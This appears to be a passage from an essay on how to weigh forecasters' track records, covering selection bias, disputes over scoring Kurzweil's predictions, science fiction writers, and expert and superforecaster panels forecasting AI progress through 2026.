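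One group first saw the names of five successful founders who had graduated, another saw five who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. The researchers used the same five companies for both lists (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), since each had one graduate and one dropout founder. They also told participants that not everyone believed the pattern and that plenty of opposite examples existed, and kept only participants who correctly answered that the examples had been selected.

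| Examples shown | Share who bet on the graduate |
|---|---|
| Five successful graduates | 87% |
| None | 47% |
| Five successful dropouts | 32% |

Participants' bets differed by 55 percentage points depending on which set of examples they saw. In every group, including the one that saw no examples, at least 74% said they were fairly confident or more. Many participants also invented reasons for their choice, although the researchers had offered none. Among people who gave an explanation, 85% of those who had seen examples of graduates explained why a graduate would do better, compared with 38% of those who had seen examples of dropouts.

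A correct bet paid $1, but the researchers gave each founder only a 1 in 500 chance of success, so a bet was worth a fifth of a cent on average. Participants therefore had little reason to think hard, and an investor with more money at stake might discount the examples more. On the other hand, the examples came without stories, whereas books and magazine profiles of successful people usually include a story and leave out the warning about selection.

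Selected examples can be good evidence under strict conditions. If dropouts are more common in a representative sample of successful founders than among founders in general, dropouts are more likely to succeed than other founders. Five rich people whom a journalist picked because they foresaw the rise of AI are not a representative sample.

### When a fortune or an invention should count

The number of bets a listener needs to see depends on how much skill improves the chance of success. Suppose the listener is at first 10% confident that someone is skilled, and sees the result of every bet. The table below gives roughly how many independent bets a skilled person would need to make before a typical record made the listener 90% confident.

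| Success rate of the skilled | Success rate of others | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 880 |
| 30% | 20% | 160 |
| 30% | 5% | 14 |

An investor who makes hundreds of separate trades could reach the figure in the top row. The middle row resembles the gap that Gompers and colleagues found between founders who had succeeded before and those who had not. No founder will start 160 companies, so even a fortune built on two or three successful ones is modest evidence. The evidence is weaker still if the money from one company paid for the next, because the bets are then not independent.

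The bets must also be about the kind of question being forecast. If a founder has repeatedly entered markets at the right time, their forecasts of when businesses will adopt a new AI product deserve some extra weight. Huang's decades of selling chips could justify extra weight for his forecast of chip demand, but they include no settled bets on whether AI could end the world, so they give little support to his 0% estimate.

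A track record also has to include the losses. Åstebro could calculate what inventors earn because the Canadian programme had a file on every invention it appraised, including the 1,016 that never reached the market. Profiling only one of the six big winners would have made inventors look like good forecasters. Public companies must report their losses, and some investment funds publish every trade, but private investors and founders can usually choose which bets to disclose.

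The bottom row of the table shows a faster way for prominent technologists to demonstrate skill. Someone whose bold predictions come true 30% of the time, compared with 5% for others, could provide strong evidence of skill by publishing about 14 unrelated predictions in advance.

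## Scored records of long-range technology predictions

Few technologists publish even 14 checkable predictions, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds. He built the first scanner that could read print in any typeface, used it in a reading machine for the blind, founded several companies and received the National Medal of Technology. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later decades.

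In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil judged 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as accurate, for a score of 86%. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the book they came from and put his accuracy at 94%, according to the science journalist John Rennie in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

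Other scorers were much harsher. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 statements from the book as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, and a second group made a separate assessment. In 2022 the engineer Dan Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

| Scorer | Predictions scored | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
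| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% (including weakly true) |
| Second group of volunteers | Same book, for 2009 | 30% (including weakly true) |
| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

### Choices that move the score

The 86% and 7% accuracy figures for Kurzweil mostly describe different predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% in an article but cited the Wikipedia list as its source, so Luu scored that list. Many of its predictions were for 2019, twenty years after the book came out, and other scorers also found Kurzweil less accurate at that range. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports that volunteers rated 52% of his predictions for 2019 simply false.

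Scorers also have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins, and their counts for one book were 108, 147 and 172. Armstrong's list counted a claim that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, separately from a remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but only trivially so. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of coming true, a scorer who marks them separately will count 70% as right on average, while one who requires all three to hold will count the sentence as right 34% of the time. Luu took the stricter approach and counted as wrong a prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only book-sized computers were in use.

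How scorers interpret a prediction's wording matters even more. One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 begins "Computer displays built into eyeglasses are also used" and describes a tiny laser that projects images onto the wearer's retinas. Kurzweil marked it correct because a few companies made such displays and some US Army units had them, and he noted that he had never called them common. Luu worked from Wikipedia's shorter version and marked it wrong, since pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999. If use by a few specialists is enough, the short version had come true before Kurzweil wrote it. Luu's objection is weaker against the original, which is more specific because it describes the laser. But few readers in 1999 would have taken "are also used" to mean a few army units.

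Kurzweil also predicted that in 2009 cables would be "disappearing" and that printers, displays and microphones would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct because wireless connections were spreading and he had not said that cables would be gone. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. Kurzweil has the better case on the word "disappearing", since something can be disappearing for a long time. But he also described wireless as the normal way to connect a display, which it was not in 2009.

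The other large choice is how to score predictions that come true late. Kurzweil rated a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He argues that the book made its predictions by decade, and that his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. He has bet the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. If that happens in 2033, Kurzweil will lose the bet, but he says that his vision of the future will still have been essentially correct. This standard is a fair way to judge a forecaster's sense of direction, but it is less useful to anyone planning around a date. Kurzweil himself says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong.

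Counting late predictions as correct raised Kurzweil's own score only from 78% to 86%. It could raise Luu's score by more. Luu marked as false the prediction that by 2019 computers would make their own art and music in all fields of the arts. AI systems that write, draw and compose are now common, so a scorer who allowed seven extra years might well mark it correct.

Leniency about missed dates needs a limit, though. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029, 18 years later than his original date, though only 15 years had passed.

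For the predictions about 2009, the volunteers' 30% to 42% is probably the fairest range, because they had no reputation to defend and did not insist that every word be right. Luu distrusts their ratings, partly because people could skip statements, which left about three ratings per statement. Luu also averaged the ratings of each of the 105 statements about 2019 and found that only three were close to "true". That count is too low because averaging pulls scores towards the middle. Only 32 statements (30%) averaged close to "false", although 52% of the individual ratings were "false".

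Even if 42% of Kurzweil's predictions were right, that is about half the rate he claimed. His honours as an inventor did not make him a good judge of his own forecasts. A forecaster's own accuracy figure should therefore count for very little until someone else has reproduced it.

### Rules for vague predictions

Scorers can settle most of these disputes before they look at the outcomes. The cases above, and others that Luu and Rennie discuss, suggest some rules for doing so.

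- Choose the book or speech in advance and take every prediction in it. Luu notes that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right can still advertise 20 hits.
- Leave out anything that only "may" happen, because no outcome could prove it wrong.
- Ask whether the prediction was already true when the forecaster made it. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be so small. If he only meant that people would carry smartphones, Rennie points out, those were already on sale.
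- Turn "common" and "most" into shares of a market. Kurzweil maintained that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, but his own essay cites a forecast that one leading type would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.
- Report late hits separately, and state how late they were.
- Have several people score each prediction without knowing who made it.

The last rule is the hardest to follow, because a scorer will recognise a famous prediction. It matters most for forecasters like Kurzweil, whom readers tend to admire or dismiss before checking anything.

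### Futurists and practitioners

Luu's review covered more than Kurzweil. To avoid choosing people already known for being right or wrong, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of them had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), gave few concrete ones. The three with enough scorable predictions did badly:

- Michio Kaku, a physicist, got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read.
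- Kurzweil got 7% right.
- Patrick Dixon, a business futurist, got 10% right in *Futurewise* (1998).

Kaku claimed an advantage over other futurists because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists and because, he said, physicists had a strong record of predicting the future. His credentials did not help him much. He expected computing to move to optical, molecular or DNA-based machines and the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020.

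Luu then tried to recall people with better records. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Luu also admired memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. The memos gave no dates for these predictions, so Luu could not score them in the same way.

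These comparisons favour the practitioners in some respects. Yegge was predicting his own field over a shorter period, although Luu found that the futurists did much worse than 50% on their near-term predictions too. Nine predictions is also a very small sample, since someone who is normally right a quarter of the time will get at least four out of nine right about one time in six. And Luu remembered these people because they had been right, though Yegge remained accurate after Luu first noticed him.

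Luu found that the better forecasters understood their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything and mainly remembered the predictions they got right. Among the better forecasters, Yegge thought Luu had scored him too generously, and Microsoft's executives criticised themselves for failing to see that a lack of backward compatibility would doom some of their products.

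Dixon's phone predictions show what detailed understanding adds to trend extrapolation. He correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but did not foresee that people who had them would have little use for extra lines.

Luu had written nearly all of the review before reading Tetlock's work, and their conclusions largely agree. Tournament volunteers' descriptions of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs barely predicted their accuracy, but Luu looked at how professional forecasters reasoned in print. The review gives limited support to the idea that relying on one big idea is a bad sign in a professional, because Luu already knew how the predictions had turned out when judging the reasoning.

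Even practitioners needed more than knowledge to predict accurately. Steve Ballmer, who led Microsoft after Bill Gates, said there was no chance that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Luu thinks Ballmer's information was as good as Gates's had been a decade earlier. Both men were very rich, so a listener could not have used their wealth to decide which of them to believe.

The economist Bryan Caplan has the best hit rate in the review, with 23 wins in 23 bets. He mostly bet against other people's unrealistic claims, and he gave 100-to-1 odds on one bet. His record is good evidence that a claim he bets against is unlikely. But no one could ever have learned of a great change in advance from it, and no one can tell from a hit rate alone whether a forecaster has Caplan's kind of skill or a habit of predicting the obvious.

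### Science fiction writers and a list from 1967

Difficulty therefore matters as much as accuracy, and one study tried to measure both. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so nobody had selected them for being right about the future.

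Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted the predictions. Scorers marked each one correct or incorrect, with a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and "hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5.

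| Writer | Correct, of those clearly right or wrong | Share correct if ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong | Hard predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, which guaranteed him one correct prediction.

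Karnofsky thinks the writers' record was mediocre but not hopeless, and that today's more careful forecasts about AI should do better. He has an interest in that conclusion because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Luu objects that some of the predictions Arb counted as right were not predictions, including a series of questions about computers in sport and a claim that something "may well" happen. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average time horizon. These are good reasons to treat the figures in the first column as upper limits. But the gap between Clarke and Heinlein on hard predictions is too large for generous scoring alone to explain.

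Professional futurists did about as well as Asimov and Clarke. In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if the average rating was "okay" or better. About 45 passed, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). The highest-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation. The experts disagreed most about vague predictions, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

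Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the list's 100 predictions to come true, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. On that reading, giving each prediction a 90% probability would produce a Brier score of 0.90, worse than the 0.5 from giving each one 50%. Kahn and Wiener had a reasonable idea of what might be invented but were far too confident in it.

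Karnofsky mentions two further studies of technology forecasts, with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, since 76% on easy questions may show less skill than Asimov's 10 out of 21 on hard ones.

### Pioneers on their own fields

Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903, so he had been too pessimistic about a machine he was building himself.

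The founders of AI mostly erred in the other direction. Muehlhauser (2016), a separate study of past AI forecasts, traced many famous quotations to their sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Kurzweil did far better on the same question. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

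The statistician I. J. Good was unusually willing to give dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his estimate moved sixteen years later. But like Luu's better forecasters, he stated a date and then changed it.

Muehlhauser found two assumptions behind the early optimism. Some researchers thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Others expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then to copy it. Both assumptions concerned unsolved problems, so the researchers could not test them using what they knew about their own programs.

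Many of these forecasts were also plans, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define as predictions that a particular course of action will succeed if someone takes it. For example, by one account John McCarthy meant his 1963 Stanford project to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Planners can list the steps they know about, but not the obstacles they haven't met. Whatley and Agar (2025) use the term "horizon bias" for the resulting tendency to think a goal is closer than it is when the steps to it seem clear. This would explain Simon's and McCarthy's forecasts but not Wright's, so a listener cannot correct every inventor's forecast by adding years.

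Simon and Minsky have also been quoted selectively. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he also analyzed the jobs in which people would keep an advantage. In 1970, the magazine *Life* quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was carelessly written, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

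Not everyone shared the views of the most optimistic founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The last group was right that it would take until at least 2022, but few people now remember their forecasts.

### Which predictions survive

Historians and scorers can only work with predictions that somebody kept, and which ones survive depends largely on fame. Kurzweil's books stayed in print, and Simon's chess forecast became a standard joke. People repeat spectacular hits and misses and forget the sensible forecasts in between. Some forecasters also make checking impossible. Whatley and Agar describe a 2022 report by a consultancy, the Future Today Institute, which predicted that synthetic biology would make ageing treatable but gave no date. When they asked about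 the firm's earlier reports, a spokesperson replied that it no longer kept them.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) developed methods for judging AI predictions and demonstrated them on five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Studying five cases closely can reveal how a forecast went wrong, but not how often forecasts by such people go wrong.

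Larger collections depend on a handful of scorers, whose mistakes can spread. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper compared many predictions of when AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So their paper is not evidence that expertise in AI is useless for predicting when it will arrive.

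Scorers also lack a record of what ordinary, well-informed people expected at the time, so they have to guess in hindsight how hard each prediction was. After Armstrong published his results, one reader remembered noting in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as a high school student, which predictions seemed right. Similar notes from a few hundred other readers in 1999 would have shown how much more Kurzweil knew than they did.

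## Panels of experts and forecasters tested on AI progress

Since 2016, several organisations have put dated questions about AI to hundreds or thousands of people at a time and kept every answer, so scorers no longer have to rely on the forecasts that became famous. AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public have all taken part, and enough questions have resolved to compare the groups.

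### Four AI results that forecasters thought unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, tried to change each other's minds, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts (specialists in the field of the question) had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

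| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

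Both groups did badly. If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 1.91 and the experts' is 1.67. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5.

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, under Bayes' rule those ratios would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A listener should therefore give AI specialists a moderate edge over superforecasters on AI benchmarks.

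In climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

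### Groups, medians and trend lines

Over all 38 questions, these errors roughly cancelled out. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier research, found surprisingly few studies that compared top forecasters with domain experts. In the best of those studies, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

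Past accuracy was the strongest signal in the Good Judgment Project, yet superforecasters had no overall advantage here. A forecasting record on world politics seems to lose much of its value on a different subject and over a three-year horizon. The superforecasters and experts still did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

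Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median would beat roughly five participants in six, so someone following a single participant would have had to pick one from the top sixth in advance to do better.

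Two mechanical rules also beat most individual forecasters. One predicted no change and the other continued the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for that is weak, and did not beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many concerned rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that move slowly.

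The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge people's views on long-run risks, since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and participants' estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With 169 people, the tournament was too small to rule out a weak link, because a true correlation of 0.1 would usually be indistinguishable from none. The results do make a strong link unlikely, at least among people as able as these. So even a good record on benchmark questions would not help much in deciding whether to believe Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% or Huang's of zero.

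More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament included few AI specialists, but AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed far more. Its surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's 2024 survey.

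For some years the researchers' record looked good. In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their 2016 answers against 32 milestones and concluded that the researchers had judged progress "just right".

The 2024 answers have held up less well. One question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median estimate in December 2024 was that AI would not solve an open problem of that class until about 2054. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years.

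The 28-year error makes the survey forecast look worse than it was, because 2054 is best understood as the year by which the combined probability reaches 50%, which leaves room for earlier dates. Respondents to these surveys give pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If the chance were the same every year, 50% by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. That is still a bad forecast, about as bad as the tournament's forecasts of the Olympiad gold.

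The wording of a question can also move the answer by decades. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their 50% date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116, even though machines that were better at every task could do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, but that bias cannot explain the error on mathematics, where the researchers' forecasts were too late. A forecaster who names a single date in an interview is presumably just as sensitive to wording, but nobody asks the question a second way to check.

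### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people answered questions about the coming year for AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Most who gave their background were early in AI careers. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The research group Epoch AI reviewed their answers after 2025 ended.

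| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
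| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close, though one was too high. Lucky timing helped, because OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. A pundit who made that forecast in November and never revised it would have been wrong within weeks. Respondents who answered after the announcement knew o3's score and raised their forecasts.

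Respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Many assumed it would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Part of this error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but Epoch calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical and biological risk rating from medium to high, and OpenAI did.

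Epoch thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else in the world. People who expect rapid progress should do well in a year of rapid progress, so how close their medians came to the results is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Within the group, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and if anything slightly less. As in the tournament, near-term accuracy did not show who was right about the longer run.

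Two respondents with established reputations as forecasters also did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly scores highly in forecasting contests, came 14th. Their ranks are consistent with past accuracy carrying over, but two people are a small sample.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies.

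*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report, attributes roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement among experts. If variation here means variance, the spread of one expert's uncertainty is only about 71% of the spread for the whole group. In that case, someone who hears a single expert's range should widen it by about 40%, even if that expert is as well informed as any other.

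The experts disagreed widely about the Millennium Prize problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the solution of September 2026 holds up, the Brier scores are 0.32 for the median, at most 0.07 for the most confident quarter and at least 0.98 for the most doubtful quarter. Over many such questions, each panel member will build a track record.

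Other early results also came faster than most of the panel expected.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled human time | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
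| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The first row looks worse for the experts than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the 33% score, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems in that period, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, each one changes the score by about seven points. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. At either figure, AI had passed the median forecast for 2026 before the year began.

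A median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and nearly all of the panel's early errors on AI capabilities were underestimates of progress. A lone forecaster who predicted faster progress than the median would often have been closer. But once a few results were in, someone using the forecasts could also have corrected the median upwards without trusting any individual.

On most questions, experts and superforecasters forecast similar levels of AI progress, and where they differ, the experts tend to expect more. Superforecasters also underestimated AI at forecasting. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, quotes one who predicted that the last step to overtaking them on a forecasting test would be "brutally hard" for AI. By July 2026, AI systems had matched superforecasters on that test,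 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Panel members can also revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round, in which the organisers repeated a first-round question for the first time. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate, and repeated questions will eventually let researchers test whether the same is true of AI forecasts.

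### Company leaders against the panels

The panel forecast much less progress than the heads of AI companies did, so as events unfolded it became easy to see which forecasts were closer. Todd, who has written guides to AI timelines and joined the panel in August 2025, compared the groups in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated 18 months of progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd thinks someone would have done "pretty well" by assuming that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

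Todd chose the questions and decided which statements by leaders to check. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and a verdict that most people were too slow fits that argument. But Todd also scored personal forecasts and published the bad ones. One predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Another gave a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027. For three of Todd's panel forecasts, the outcome fell inside the stated range or was on course to, and the two clear misses were much too slow.

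The verdict on leaders is a rule of thumb rather than a score because they rarely attach probabilities to their claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses a stricter method and gives them much lower marks. The anonymous website tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By early September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as a hit, the Olympiad gold. The other four missed their deadlines. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it nearly right. Kurzweil and his critics disagreed over the same point. Five predictions, chosen because they were loud, are too few to give a reliable hit rate.

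Todd's rule is ambiguous for longer forecasts. A delay of up to 12 months on a six-month prediction could mean that things happen up to a year later than leaders predict, whatever the length of the forecast, or that they take up to three times as long as predicted.

| Leader's forecast | If the delay is up to one year | If the delay is up to threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 18 months |
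| 2 years | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 6 years |
| 5 years | 5 to 6 years | 5 to 15 years |

Eighteen months of results can't show which of the two columns is right. A firm deciding which software to buy next year can use Todd's rule without knowing this, but a government planning for the 2030s needs to know it first.

### Why most forecasters were too slow

Progress itself sped up. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also admits to thinking of benchmark scores in the wrong units, since early in a steady exponential trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Even with the right units, extrapolating the trend on FrontierMath would have given too low a forecast. The ratio of solved to unsolved problems rose about 2.2-fold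 between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Another year at that rate would have taken AI to about 60% by the end of 2026, so a forecaster who missed the actual 94% made no obvious mistake.

Acceleration after 2024 explains less about the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters already predicted much less AI progress than experts did. Their habit of starting from base rates is a likelier cause. It works well for wars, elections and treaties, where things usually stay as they are, and it worked for climate technology. It fails when the future depends on a different process from the one that produced the past record. Panel members who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem often pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another by the end of 2040 is about 46%, so 30% for a solution with substantial help from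 AI was a sensible answer, but the rate measures how fast human mathematicians work.

Neither explanation accounts for the company leaders, who see unreleased models and know what their companies are about to train. This private information should help most over the next several months, the range in which Todd found leaders most useful. The panel offers some evidence against this explanation, because computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, and few of those 20 would know what a chief executive knows. If private information is the reason, listeners should give leaders extra weight on next year's models but little on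 the state of the world in 2040.

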